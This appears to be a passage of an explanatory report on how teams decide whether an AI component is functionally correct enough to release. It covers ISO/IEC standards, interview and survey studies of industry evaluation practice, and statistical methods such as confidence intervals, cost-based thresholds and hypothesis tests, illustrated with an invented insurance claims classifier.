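# Deciding whether an AI system is correct enough to release: industry practice and statistical methods

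## What it means for an AI component to be functionally correct

An AI component is a part of a software product whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a classifier that sorts insurance claims and a language-model assistant that answers customers' letters. Such components sometimes give wrong outputs even when their developers have made no mistake. Before releasing one, a team must therefore decide from a limited number of test cases whether the component is right often enough.

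Software engineers take the term "functional correctness" from SQuaRE, a family of software quality standards that the international bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly.

### From a property to a rate

ISO/IEC 25010, the general product quality standard for all kinds of software, defines functional correctness in its current edition as the "capability of a product to provide accurate results when used by intended users" (ISO/IEC, 2023). For ordinary software, this is nearly a yes-or-no matter. A payroll program that calculates the wrong tax for one employee in fifty has a bug, even if the other forty-nine results are correct.

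ISO/IEC 25059 extends the same quality model to AI systems but treats functional correctness as a matter of degree, namely how far a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision" (ISO/IEC, 2023). A note adds that AI systems, particularly those using machine learning, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A later clause explains that some rate of error is normal in these systems' outputs, so evaluators have to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully.

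Why a wrong answer should be a bug in one kind of software and a normal event in another depends on what the developers know when they start. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, set this out with a formula they take from the software theorist Michael Jackson:

E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification of the machine (which outputs it gives for which inputs) and R for what the stakeholders require. The formula means that if E is true and the machine behaves as S prescribes, the requirements in R are met. In the payroll case, E includes the tax rules. An expert can in principle write those down in full, so any wrong payslip comes from a mistake in the specification or the code.

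Nobody can write down E for tumours in tomography scans. If anyone could state exactly how the features of a scan relate to the nature of a tumour, a learned model would be unnecessary. Developers instead have a collection of recorded scans, a very small part of all the scans the environment could produce. They fit a model to the collection and aim for acceptable behaviour on scans outside it. The model will satisfy R on most inputs and fail on the rest, and Lavazza and Morasca regard the existence of those failures as "intrinsic" and "unavoidable".

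Checking the code for faults is therefore not enough to decide whether an AI component is functionally correct. Lavazza and Morasca point out that a program that implements its learning algorithm wrongly might still give better results than a faithful implementation. Users care whether the results reach an acceptable level. Lavazza and Morasca propose to check this by dividing the number of cases the system handles correctly by the number tried, and comparing the result with a minimum that the stakeholders choose. For a diagnostic system, the minimum might be the average accuracy of a group of doctors. The functional correctness of an AI component is then the degree to which it gives the right results for its stated task, measured as a rate.

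ISO and IEC are revising ISO/IEC 25059. ISO's national members had from December 2025 to March 2026 to vote and comment on the draft second edition, a stage called enquiry. ISO lists the draft at the close of voting. A third-party summary, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, refers to a final draft, which would be a later stage, but ISO's listing does not confirm this. The European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, has a publication date of July 2027. The 2023 text stands until a second edition appears. The revision mainly adds a quality model for AI services and a heading for environmental sustainability. It changes little for correctness, keeping the definition of functional correctness and the note about "all observed circumstances".

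Neither edition's definition specifies how high the rate should be or how to establish it. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the 2023 standard as high-level because anyone applying it in industry must still supply concrete metrics and thresholds. To address this gap, ISO has approved a project to revise a companion document, ISO/IEC 25058, so that it provides quality measures for the AI model, but the project is at an early stage.

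A draft of the general measurement standard, ISO/IEC 25023, is further along and gives an idea of what such measures look like. It uses one formula, 1 − A/B, at two levels (ISO/IEC, 2026). For "functional correctness", B is the number of functions under consideration and A is the number that are incorrect. For the "functional accuracy" of a single function, B is the number of test cases and A is the number that miss the required threshold. An AI component is usually one function of a larger product, so the second measure is the one that matches correctness as a rate. In the draft's example, an object recogniser that misclassifies 10 images out of 100 has a functional accuracy of 0.9. The draft notes that such values depend on the adequacy of the test cases, but it gives no margin of uncertainty for the 0.9. With only 100 images that margin is wide, from about 83% to 94% by a standard calculation.

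### Test cases and the oracle problem

Computing a rate of right answers requires a way to recognise them. A test case therefore has two parts, an input and a means of judging the output. For a classifier, the means of judging is usually a stored label, such as the category that an experienced claims handler gave to the claim. Evaluators call the answer they treat as correct the ground truth, although a handler can be mistaken and two handlers can disagree.

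Testers use the word oracle for whatever tells them whether an output is right, and the difficulty of finding one is the test oracle problem. It exists for ordinary software too. For AI it is worse, because, as Albertini and colleagues observe, the correct output is often undefined or uncertain, or open only to approximation. The difficulty takes different forms:

- The right answer exists but arrives late. A missed tumour may come to light only months after the scan.
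- The right answer exists but nobody knows it. For most chess positions no one can say which move is best against every possible reply.
- Many different answers are right. Two replies to a customer's letter can share hardly a sentence and both be perfectly good, so a comparison with one stored reply would mark a good answer wrong.

Teams often avoid the problem by agreeing on what will count as correct. One of the systems that Albertini and colleagues studied estimates the free space on the cargo deck of an offshore oil platform from a photograph. A domain expert works out by hand the lowest and highest acceptable figures for each image, and any estimate within that range counts as correct. The business requirement was a correct estimate for at least 70% of the test images. The resulting rate depends on the width of the expert's ranges as well as the quality of the model, so wider ranges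 would have produced a higher score from the same estimates.

### Offline scores and correctness in use

An offline metric is a score that a team computes on stored test cases before release. The simplest is accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right. Another is recall, the share of an important kind of case, such as fraudulent payments, that the system finds.

The team, however, wants to know how often the system will be right once people are using it. Operational correctness is the rate at which a deployed system is right on the inputs it receives in use. Lavazza and Morasca make much the same distinction between accuracy on the data that developers hold and accuracy on all the data that the environment could produce. They note that the second usually cannot be computed because there are too many possible inputs.

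Operational correctness depends on the operational profile, meaning the kinds of input a system receives in use and how often each occurs. A plain count over all possible inputs would give a rare case the same weight as an everyday one, even though users meet the everyday case far more often. The same model can therefore have different rates of correctness at an insurer that handles mostly car accidents and at one that handles mostly storm damage.

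In statistical terms, the inputs the system will receive in use are the population, and the test cases are a sample. The offline score is exact for the sample but only an estimate for the population.

### A classifier that scores 92%

In an invented example, an insurer has built a classifier that decides whether to pay each incoming claim quickly or pass it to a human investigator. Managers require it to be right at least 90% of the time. The team draws 500 past claims, treats the decisions of experienced handlers as ground truth, and finds that the classifier agrees with them on 460, or 92%. This is above the required 90%, but it is not enough to settle whether the classifier should be released.

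The 92% figure is a point estimate, the best single guess at the rate in the population. Another 500 claims from the same files would have given a slightly different number, perhaps 91% or 93.4%, even though the classifier was the same. A lucky sample can also hide a shortfall. If the classifier's true rate were exactly 90%, about one sample in thirteen would still contain 460 or more right answers (92%). Albertini and colleagues warn that a single average like this can create "a false sense of confidence".

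A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. For 460 right answers out of 500, the best estimate is 92%, and the 95% interval runs from about 89% to about 94%. Most of that range lies above the required 90%, but the test has too few answers to rule out a true rate slightly below it, so it does not show whether the classifier meets the requirement.

The "95%" describes the method, not the particular range. If the team repeatedly drew fresh samples of 500 claims and computed an interval from each by the same method, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Any one interval either contains it or does not, and the team cannot tell which from the numbers alone. Albertini and colleagues are a little loose on this point when they write that, for a recall of 89% with an interval from 87% to 91%, the true performance lies in that range "with high statistical confidence".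 This reading does little harm in practice, provided the reader remembers that the method depends on a random sample from the right population and on sound ground truth.

### Precise, representative and relevant

Behind the single figure of 92% there are three separate questions, and a good answer to one of them does nothing for the others.

**Is the score precise?** A confidence interval measures this, and more test cases make it narrower. With 46 right out of 50, the score would also be 92%, but the interval would run from about 81% to 97%. With 4,600 right out of 5,000, it would run from 91.2% to 92.7%, and the insurer could fairly say that the classifier had passed, as far as chance in the selection of test cases is concerned.

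**Is the sample representative?** Suppose that 400 of the 500 test claims concerned cars and 100 concerned homes, and that the classifier was right on 380 of the car claims (95%) and 80 of the home claims (80%). The total is 460, as before. Now suppose that in use the two kinds of claim arrive in equal numbers. The expected rate is then 87.5%, midway between 95% and 80%, and the classifier misses its requirement. Testing more cases in the old proportions would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, 92%, and make the error harder to suspect. The interval cannot reveal the problem because it is calculated only from the number of cases and the number right. The team has to find out what the operational profile looks like.

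**Is the metric the right one?** Suppose instead that 50 of the 500 claims needed an investigator. A program that paid every claim without reading it would be right on the other 450 and score exactly 90%. The classifier that got 460 right could be nearly as bad. It could have found 20 of the 50 doubtful claims, missed 30, and wrongly sent 10 sound ones to an investigator. Its accuracy would then be 92%, but its recall on doubtful claims would be 40%. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a missed claim costs, which the accuracy figure doesn't show, however carefully it is estimated. For the other system that Albertini and colleagues evaluated, a detector of credit card fraud, a missed fraud was the costly error. The requirement was therefore a recall of at least 98% and did not include overall accuracy.

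## How teams decide today: what surveys and interviews found

Most of what researchers know about how teams decide to release an AI component comes from interviews and small surveys. The researchers mostly asked about testing, quality or deployment in general, and participants described their release rules in their answers. These rules differ somewhat between predictive models, whose outputs can usually be checked against a stored label, and products built on language models, whose outputs somebody often has to read and judge.

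### Predictive models: a threshold or the current version

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* during the 2021–22 academic year. The engineers maintained models in production for uses including self-driving cars, banking, advertising and customer support. Before releasing a new model, they typically computed a metric such as accuracy on labelled cases not used in training. They then checked whether the result was better than the current model's score from its own evaluation.

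"Better than the current version" is a convenient rule because the team doesn't have to decide how often the system must be correct. But if the current version is poor, a new one can pass and still be poor. Chance also has a large effect when the two versions are close. A new version exactly as good as the old one will score higher on a fresh test nearly half the time.

Ten of the 18 engineers said their teams keep adding recent failures to the test cases, which complicates comparing a new model with the current one. At one small company, every failed prediction goes into a queue that three people work through once a week, and analysts then collect more cases of the same sort. If the test has changed since the current model passed it, the team has to run that model again on the new cases, or it will be comparing scores from two different tests. Adding failures also makes the test set harder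 than ordinary use, so its score is no longer a fair estimate of the error rate users will see.

The other common rule is to require a fixed minimum score, as with the two systems that Albertini and colleagues evaluated. *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, by Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues, gives the example of a developer who measures an image classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures and considers it fit to deploy if the score is satisfactory. The paper calls this a common strategy but does not count how many teams follow it. Under this rule, a system below the required accuracy is more likely to pass by chance when the test is small. Suppose the insurer's classifier needs to be right 90% of the time and its true rate is 88%. It will still score 90% or more on about one in three tests of 100 cases, and about one in eleven tests of 500.

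Cannavale and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,018 test files from open-source machine-learning projects by their main purpose. It classified 46% as smoke tests, which check little more than that the program runs without crashing. One example, from the chemistry library DeepChem, trains a model on a small dataset and then requires a score of at least 0.9 on that same dataset. This threshold only confirms that the model can learn, not that it is ready for release.

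The 46% is a rough figure. The language model's label matched the researchers' own in only 17 of the 35 files they checked, although they found most of its other labels defensible. A search for test files can also miss evaluations that a team runs in a notebook or a separate script.

Colleagues can reach different verdicts even with a clear rule if they apply it differently. Seven of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed recalled bugs caused by this. At a retailer, everyone working on one model had their own slightly modified copy of the evaluation notebook until the company began to standardize them. An engineer at a self-driving car company described a stricter process, with written evaluation guidelines and a queue that changes had to pass through in order. The process slowed the team down, but the engineer thought the delay was worthwhile.

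A better overall score does not always lead to a release either. A cloud computing engineer described a system that allocates computing resources among customers. The company sometimes held back changes that improved average performance because of how they would affect its most critical customers, such as hospitals early in the Covid pandemic.

### Watching a limited release

Ten of the 18 engineers described releasing new models in stages, usually between one and four, after the offline test. A model might first run in "shadow" mode, where it makes predictions on live inputs that users never see, and then serve 1% of traffic. The team evaluates it again before each increase. One engineer said the whole process could take several months.

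Three engineers said that the gains from a new idea tend to shrink at later stages. Chance alone would produce some of that shrinkage, because a team that tries many ideas and keeps those with the highest offline scores will tend to keep some that scored well by luck.

More recent interviews found much the same practice. For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from 15 companies in five countries, most of whom worked on predictive models such as fraud detectors and recommendation systems. Three of them complained that offline accuracy often fails to match a model's value to the business. They therefore use canary releases, which give a new version to a small share of users first, under 5% in their case. If the business figures look poor, they return to the old version at once; otherwise, they widen the release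 step by step. Wang and colleagues later surveyed 50 other practitioners to check their main findings, but did not include canary releases among them, so the 5% figure comes from three people.

The rule at this stage amounts to "nothing bad happened". Its reliability depends on whether wrong outputs would show up in the figures the team watches. For example, an insurer that tracked complaints during a limited release would hear from customers whose valid claims the classifier had delayed, but not from customers whose doubtful claims it had approved.

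### Correctness against speed, cost and the calendar

Wang and colleagues asked their 15 interviewees to rate nine qualities of a model from 1 to 5. Correctness rated highest, with eleven people giving it a 5 and four giving it a 4. But the reasons they gave show that when a model has to answer while a user waits, teams treat speed and cost as fixed limits and often give up some correctness to meet them. A data scientist who builds recommendation systems said that a company trying to turn a profit prefers small, cheap models with "acceptable accuracy". Another, in advertising and online retail, said that more than 30% of users give up on a search that takes longer than a second. Speed matters far less for a model that prepares reports overnight, and one interviewee who worked with such a model rated efficiency at 1.

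In the follow-up survey, the 50 respondents gave an average of 4.16 out of 5 to the statement that teams working in real time optimize speed and cost while keeping correctness within acceptable limits. Those limits matter most for the release decision, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for them and do not describe how teams set them.

Another weakness of their survey is that respondents rated ready-made statements, which are easy to agree with. All eight findings scored 3.98 or higher, which is reasonable evidence that the statements sound familiar to practitioners, but does not show how many teams work in the way described.

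One of those statements concerns drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the right answers to them. Monitoring for drift is unpopular. One interviewee thought it was too late to retrain once performance had fallen, and another had seen drift alarms miss real changes and go off for harmless ones. Four of the 15 interviewees instead retrain on a fixed trigger. One refreshes a recommendation model weekly, another updates a fraud detector seasonally, a third retrains after finding 50 new forged documents, and the fourth retrains after collecting 100 new web pages. Survey respondents gave this practice an average of 4.00, though one objected that new data does not necessarily make a better model.

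The objection applies directly to release decisions because every retrained model is a new version. A team that retrains weekly must decide whether to release a model 52 times a year, and Wang and colleagues do not report what check, if any, each new version has to pass. Shankar and colleagues had found that retraining intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and that no interviewee had a scientific procedure for choosing one. One team based its interval on training time, because a run took three to four hours and the next could then start.

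### Language-model products: reading outputs and going by feel

Teams that build on language models have the same decision to make with less to go on. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most of them used existing models through a vendor's interface and built products around them, such as tools for clinical notes, legal research and municipal services. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices:

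| Practice | Interviewees, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Informal trying-out ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Turning broad aims into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Making one-off methods reusable | 11 |
| Agreeing internally on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
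| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |

In a vibe check, someone tries the product on a few inputs and judges the results by feel. One interviewee called such checks "irreplaceable", but only three interviewees could explain clearly what they did. The designer of a creative-writing assistant had the most orderly method. This designer ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud to hear whether they sounded like a real person, scored them out of ten in a spreadsheet and kept the prompt with the best scores. A data scientist who builds tools for law enforcement starts with informal prompting to learn what to look for, then runs a structured batch with different prompts, models and settings, and has users rate the results.

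Some teams looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a large general benchmark on its own product. One engineer in process automation described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for this purpose. Others also complained that a model's score on a general exam does little to show whether a particular assistant will refer to the right file. Three of the 19 used an LLM judge, a language model that marks another system's outputs. Another rejected the idea because nobody could trace how the judge produced its marks.

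*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes more exactly how such checking ends in a release. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners before designing a tool for improving prompts. On one team, three developers met for one to two hours at a time to query the system and read the logs. After roughly 100 queries in all, they finalized the prompt if the results "looked good". On another team, staff could review outputs only about once a month, so most changes in between relied on intuition. A third practitioner spent two months adjusting prompts. Accuracy rose, and at some point the team "just had to settle".

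The same five practitioners used a proper test set, with hand-labelled outputs and calculated scores, mainly when they wanted more confidence or had to convince a client or manager. The audience can also affect the choice of metric. One person whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed chose the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, because the team wanted to present one number that people could follow even if they did not know what F1 meant.

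Findings from Microsoft are similar, so small teams and limited resources don't seem to explain all of this. Van der Maden and colleagues also summarize a study of the company by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to that summary, manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort, 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

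### When a low score changes nothing

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. This is the "results-actionability gap" in the paper's title, and it covers two different problems.

One problem is the lack of an agreed response to a bad score. A researcher at a company that makes case-management software had helped colleagues choose a metric called "groundedness", which measures whether the documents a customer supplied support the assistant's answer. They chose it largely because it was the option people rejected least. When the researcher asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product for bad scores, nobody answered. The most anyone offered was to "monitor for trends". The team measured groundedness but had no required score to compare the result with.

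The other problem is finding the cause of a poor result, which may be the prompt, the model, its settings, the document retrieval step, or several of these together. A designer working on municipal services said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to act on if nobody knows what caused it. Van der Maden and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time and measuring after each change. They also suggest that teams write down in advance, for each component, the most likely failure, how they would notice it and what they could adjust.

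Only the first of these problems hinders a release decision, because a team can refuse to release a product without knowing why it fails. In practice, though, a team that cannot see how to fix a fault is under pressure to overlook it. One data scientist said that when findings arrive late in development without a remedy, everyone decides to go live and deal with the problem later. Known faults then stay in the product because nobody ever commits the resources to remove them.

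### Agents: a person approves the result

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search or a company database. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents already in use. It drew on 20 case studies and 306 survey responses, collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot.

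The study's best-known figure is that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily" on human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. Twenty-three chose human checking (74%), 16 an LLM judge (52%) and 13 fixed rules (42%). So about three-quarters of these respondents use human checking, but the question did not establish whether it is their main method. The 31 were not a random sample; if they had been, the 95% interval for the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%.

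Human checking happens both during development, when experts help write test questions and judge the answers, and in operation, when a person approves what the agent proposes. In one case study, an agent recommends how to handle a fault in a live computer system, and engineers decide whether to follow the recommendation. Of 60 deployed agents in the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

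If an engineer reviews every proposal, a team can release an agent that is wrong fairly often, provided the engineer catches the errors. Many of the teams seem to reason this way. They start with the company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm, or let the agent read data but not change anything. When a person checks the agent's work, the release decision should depend on how often the two together get things right, but the number of teams that use human checking doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

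Fifteen of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies (75%) had no benchmark set, meaning a collection of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Of the five teams that had built a set, one wrote it from scratch with expert answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

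The teams had reasons for not using a benchmark. In regulated fields there is little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that makes voice agents customizes its product so heavily for each client that no single test would suit them all. For an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, the only natural feedback is a financial loss or a delay for a patient, which arrives much later. Coding agents are easier to evaluate, because teams can check whether the code compiles and passes its tests.

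Every case-study team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. In the arrangement that Pan and colleagues describe, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample allows a team to estimate how often the judge accepts a wrong answer, which few of the other practices in these studies would reveal.

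### Whether the new version is better

Language-model products change often because teams edit prompts and vendors replace models. One team in Pan and colleagues' case studies kept old models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break a working agent.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 27 companies with AI products, all affiliated with one startup accelerator. The survey, run in December 2025 and January 2026, asked whether companies were confident after each model update or prompt change that the new version was better. Seventeen companies (63%) reported low confidence, two reported none, and seven reported high confidence. The question did not yet apply to the remaining company.

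Their other answers partly explain the low confidence. Seven companies had no explicit evaluation criteria, and nine relied on a small set of model examples inspected by hand. Only three had a structured test set with automated scoring, while six fed the results of A/B tests back into development. At 19 of the 27 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

Lu and colleagues used these results to argue for their own benchmark, and the question measures companies' confidence rather than how often they are right. A confident company may have a good test or may never have looked closely. Still, low confidence is telling, because the respondents have a commercial interest in believing that their product is improving.

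### Where statistics enter the decision

The clearest example of a statistical release rule comes from Shankar and colleagues' interview with an engineer at a website builder. The company releases a changed model to all users only if it brings a statistically significant increase in the share of people who subscribe. The rule accounts for chance, but it is based on subscriptions, so a model could pass without being right more often than before.

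None of the other rules involves a confidence interval around an accuracy score or a calculation of how many cases a test needs. Nobody explains the numbers that do appear, such as the 100 queries before a team fixed its prompt. If those three developers had counted their results and found 92 good answers out of 100, the 95% interval would have run from about 85% to 96%. Even that calculation would assume that the queries resembled those of real users, which developers cannot ensure when they make up the queries themselves.

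The fact that interviewees didn't mention statistics is only weak evidence that their teams don't use them. Software for A/B tests commonly calculates statistical significance automatically, so some teams may use statistics without thinking to mention it. For their own survey, Pan and colleagues calculated 95% intervals around some of the figures by resampling the responses 1,000 times, a method called the bootstrap.

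The studies also include little information on how many cases teams usually test on, or how much better a new version must score than the current one to count as an improvement. Without those two numbers, nobody can work out how often a team's rule lets a bad version through.

### Who answered

All these samples are small, and none is random. Shankar and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and van der Maden and colleagues found interviewees largely through their own professional networks, referrals or open calls online. Pan and colleagues started with large technology companies in their network and widened the search from there. They also advertised their survey at events for people who build agents and on an online course, and they warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Lu and colleagues invited 50 companies, and 27 replied. The Microsoft figures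 cover only one company.

The people who answer such requests are probably more interested in evaluation than most, so the interviews with language-model teams would make practice look more thorough than it is. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed teams that gave up formal evaluation altogether. Pan and colleagues looked for agents already in use, so they largely missed projects that teams tested and then abandoned.

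People may also describe their own work too favorably. Besides sorting test files, Cannavale and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Fifty-nine said they used adversarial testing, which tries inputs designed to fool a model, at least about once a month. Only one of the 2,018 test files was mainly for adversarial testing. Most respondents worked in companies, while the files came from open-source projects, but the gap is still wide enough to cast doubt on self-reports.

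### Is informal checking a stage or a necessity?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this reliance on judging by eye. Some see it as a stage that the field will outgrow. Van der Maden and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues, who studied text-generation systems before the recent boom in language models, described practitioners as being in an "in-between phase", and that Nahar and colleagues treated manual testing as a burden. Many practitioners seem to agree, calling their own methods "not at all scientific" and hoping to make them more systematic.

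Lee and Kahng built a tool that turns each failure a developer notices into several labelled test cases and runs every later prompt against the growing set. In a trial with 16 people, participants built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions with this tool than with a simpler one.

Van der Maden and colleagues themselves take the opposing view. They regard vibe checks and similar methods as a necessary adaptation to language models, and think researchers should support these methods, not try to replace them. They argue that a general-purpose model has to serve a particular setting that no public benchmark covers. Its outputs vary from run to run, and users can reasonably disagree about which are good. Familiar metrics often fail to match what users experience, and new evaluation frameworks seem to take more time to learn than they save. They also point out that three separate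 studies of quite different organizations all found people relying on manual checks.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of time would produce the same pattern. At most of the companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, developers fitted testing in around their other work.

The argument from disagreement among users is better, and one interview illustrates it. A team building a training chatbot showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The developers had not noticed this, and none of their metrics would have detected it. But the chatbot had also passed the developers' own vibe checks, so the example counts against those too. The team needed a wider range of people to look at the chatbot. Once someone has identified the fault, the team can survey a larger group of users to measure how often they find replies patronizing and whether a new prompt makes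 this less common.

Informal checking is therefore hard to replace as a way of finding out what can go wrong, and van der Maden and colleagues make a good case for doing it more carefully. But a team cannot use it to measure how often things go wrong, because nobody counts the failures or controls which inputs people try. Some practitioners already separate finding failures from measuring how often they occur, like the data scientist who explores by hand and then has users rate a structured batch. A release decision needs both, and a team can measure the failure rate only after deciding what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept.

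## Turning a business need into a requirement that can be tested

Requests for AI components are often too vague to test. The insurer's managers might ask for a classifier "accurate enough to take routine claims off the handlers' desks". Lavazza and Morasca give a similar example, "precision should be satisfactory", and argue for quantitative requirements that a team can check. Without a number and a definition, two people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the system passed.

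A testable requirement needs a metric, a specification limit (the lowest value of the metric that stakeholders will accept), a population of inputs, and an allowed risk of being wrong. For the insurer, it might read:

> On car and home claims, in the proportions received over a year, the classifier matches the decision of a panel of senior handlers more than 90% of the time. The team accepts a 5% risk of releasing a classifier that does not meet this requirement.

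Lavazza and Morasca point out that no one can realistically expect a system to meet its requirement on every possible test set. Even so, people tend to leave the allowed risk out of the requirement because it sounds like permission to fail. Lavazza and Morasca suggest stating the requirement as an average with a standard deviation, or as a probability of meeting the limit, but they do not work out either version.

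### Human performance, the old system and contracts

Lavazza and Morasca suggest the average accuracy of a group of doctors as the minimum for a diagnostic system, but a system that only matches this average can be less accurate than half the doctors in the group. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention a stricter standard, performing as well as "a good physician".

The insurer needs someone other than the handlers, such as the senior panel, to judge both the handlers and the classifier. If the handlers' own decisions are the ground truth, the handlers score 100% by construction and no classifier can beat them. The human benchmark is also uncertain. If the panel agrees with ordinary handlers on 180 of 200 claims, the agreement rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%. The managers can agree to treat 90% as the limit. Otherwise, the team has to test the handlers and the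 classifier on the same claims and analyse the difference in accuracy.

The system being replaced is another source for the requirement. ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024), a technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems, recommends benchmarking a new system against the approach it replaces. It also suggests that a panel of experts review the test results when the new system takes over experts' judgement. The old system's error rate is one the organization has tolerated, although perhaps nobody chose it. The team should measure it again on current inputs, since a figure from three years ago may reflect a different mix of claims.

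A contract that specifies only an accuracy figure leaves room for dispute. A supplier who promises "95% accuracy" without naming the population of inputs can meet the promise by testing on easy ones. The buyer should therefore specify the population, who draws the test cases from it, and who judges the answers.

### Working out the limit from costs

Suppose that each right decision by the classifier saves the insurer €4 of a handler's time, and each wrong one costs €36 in overpayments, complaints and rework. If p is the share of right decisions, the average gain per claim is

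4p − 36(1 − p)

The insurer's average gain per claim is positive only when p is above 36/(4 + 36), or 90%. More generally, if a right answer saves S and a wrong one costs C, automation pays only when the rate of right answers is above C/(S + C). At 92%, the insurer gains €0.80 per claim, or €8,000 on 10,000 claims. At 88%, it loses the same amount.

The €36 is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, and the limit depends heavily on it. The limit would be 95% if a wrong decision cost €76, and 80% if it cost €16. Both amounts should be measured against what would have happened without the classifier, so a mistake that the handler would have made anyway is not an extra cost. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the system. Including a running cost of €0.40 per claim raises the limit to 36.40/40, or 91%.

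How accurate an assistant must be depends heavily on how many of its errors human reviewers catch. Suppose an assistant drafts replies to customers. A good draft saves the handler four minutes, and a bad one wastes one minute before the handler rejects it. If the handler catches every bad draft, the assistant saves time overall when more than 20% of its drafts are good. If the handler misses one bad draft in ten, and each bad reply that reaches a customer takes 36 minutes to put right, a bad draft wastes an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 36 = 4.5 minutes. The minimum share of good drafts then rises to 4.5/(4 + 4.5), or about 53%. A team that relies on review therefore needs to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss before it can set a minimum for the assistant.

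A single cost for every mistake is often too crude. In the earlier example, the classifier made 40 mistakes on 500 claims. It missed 30 doubtful claims and sent 10 sound ones to an investigator. If a missed claim costs €45 and a needless investigation €9, the average mistake costs €36, as before, and the classifier gains €400 on the 500 claims. A second classifier with 10 misses and 30 needless investigations would also be 92% accurate but would gain €1,120. An insurer with these costs would do better to set separate limits for the two kinds of mistake, or to use the average gain per claim as its metric.

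### The requirement as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test starts from an assumption and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. For a release decision, the assumption is that the system is not good enough:

- Null hypothesis: the true rate is 90% or lower.
- Alternative: the true rate is above 90%.

The team releases the classifier only if the test results reject the null hypothesis. It could still release a bad system, one whose true rate is at or below the limit, or hold back a good one. The allowed risk, which statisticians call the significance level, caps the chance of releasing a bad system. The chance of holding back a good system depends on how far its true rate is above the limit and on how many cases the team tests.

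Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. A requirement is clearer without those names, because ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), on measuring classifiers, instead uses "type I error" for a single false alarm by the classifier and "type II error" for a single miss.

With 500 test claims and an allowed risk of 5%, the classifier needs 462 right answers, or 92.4%, to pass. A classifier whose true rate was exactly 90% would get at least 462 right in only about 4% of such tests. The insurer's classifier got 460 right, two too few, so under this rule the team would not release it yet.

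The usual rule is to release if the score reaches the limit, which here means 450 right answers. The two rules give very different chances of release:

| True rate of the classifier | Released if it scores 90% or more | Released if the test rejects "90% or lower" |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 54% | 4% |
| 92% | 95% | 41% |
| 94% | over 99% | 94% |

Under the usual rule, a classifier whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes about half the time, however many test cases the team uses, because its score is as likely to land above 90% as below. Testing the hypothesis removes most of this risk, but with 500 cases it also rejects a classifier with a true rate of 92% more often than not. The team should therefore also choose a true rate at which it would regret rejecting the system, say 94%, because the number of test cases it needs depends on the gap between that rate and the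 limit.

The result also depends on which assumption the test starts from. A team could instead assume that the classifier is good enough and hold it back only if the data reject that. With 50 test claims and the same 5% risk, the team would then release a classifier that got 41 right, or 82%, because so small a test can reject only a very poor result. If the team assumed that the classifier was not good enough until the data showed otherwise, the classifier would need to get 49 right. Lavazza and Morasca describe the more lenient test for systems already in use, by analogy with factory quality control, where inspectors treat a process as sound until enough evidence builds up against it. That is more reasonable for a system with a good record than for one without a record.

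### How much risk to allow

A manager could fairly object that a 5% limit on risk is too strict for the insurer. With the costs above, a classifier at 91% gains as much as one at 89% loses. A company that cared only about its average profit, and knew nothing about the classifier beyond its test results, would release it whenever the best estimate was above 90%.

The case for more caution depends on consequences that the €4 and €36 figures leave out. Withdrawing a released system can be expensive, and its mistakes may go unnoticed for months. Holding back a good system usually causes only a delay, since the team can test more claims and try again. A risk of 20% may be sensible when these differences are small, as with a drafting tool that staff can switch off, but even 5% may be far too high if a wrong output could injure someone. The 5% figure is a convention from scientific research and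 is not based on the cost of a bad release.

### Several metrics and several kinds of input

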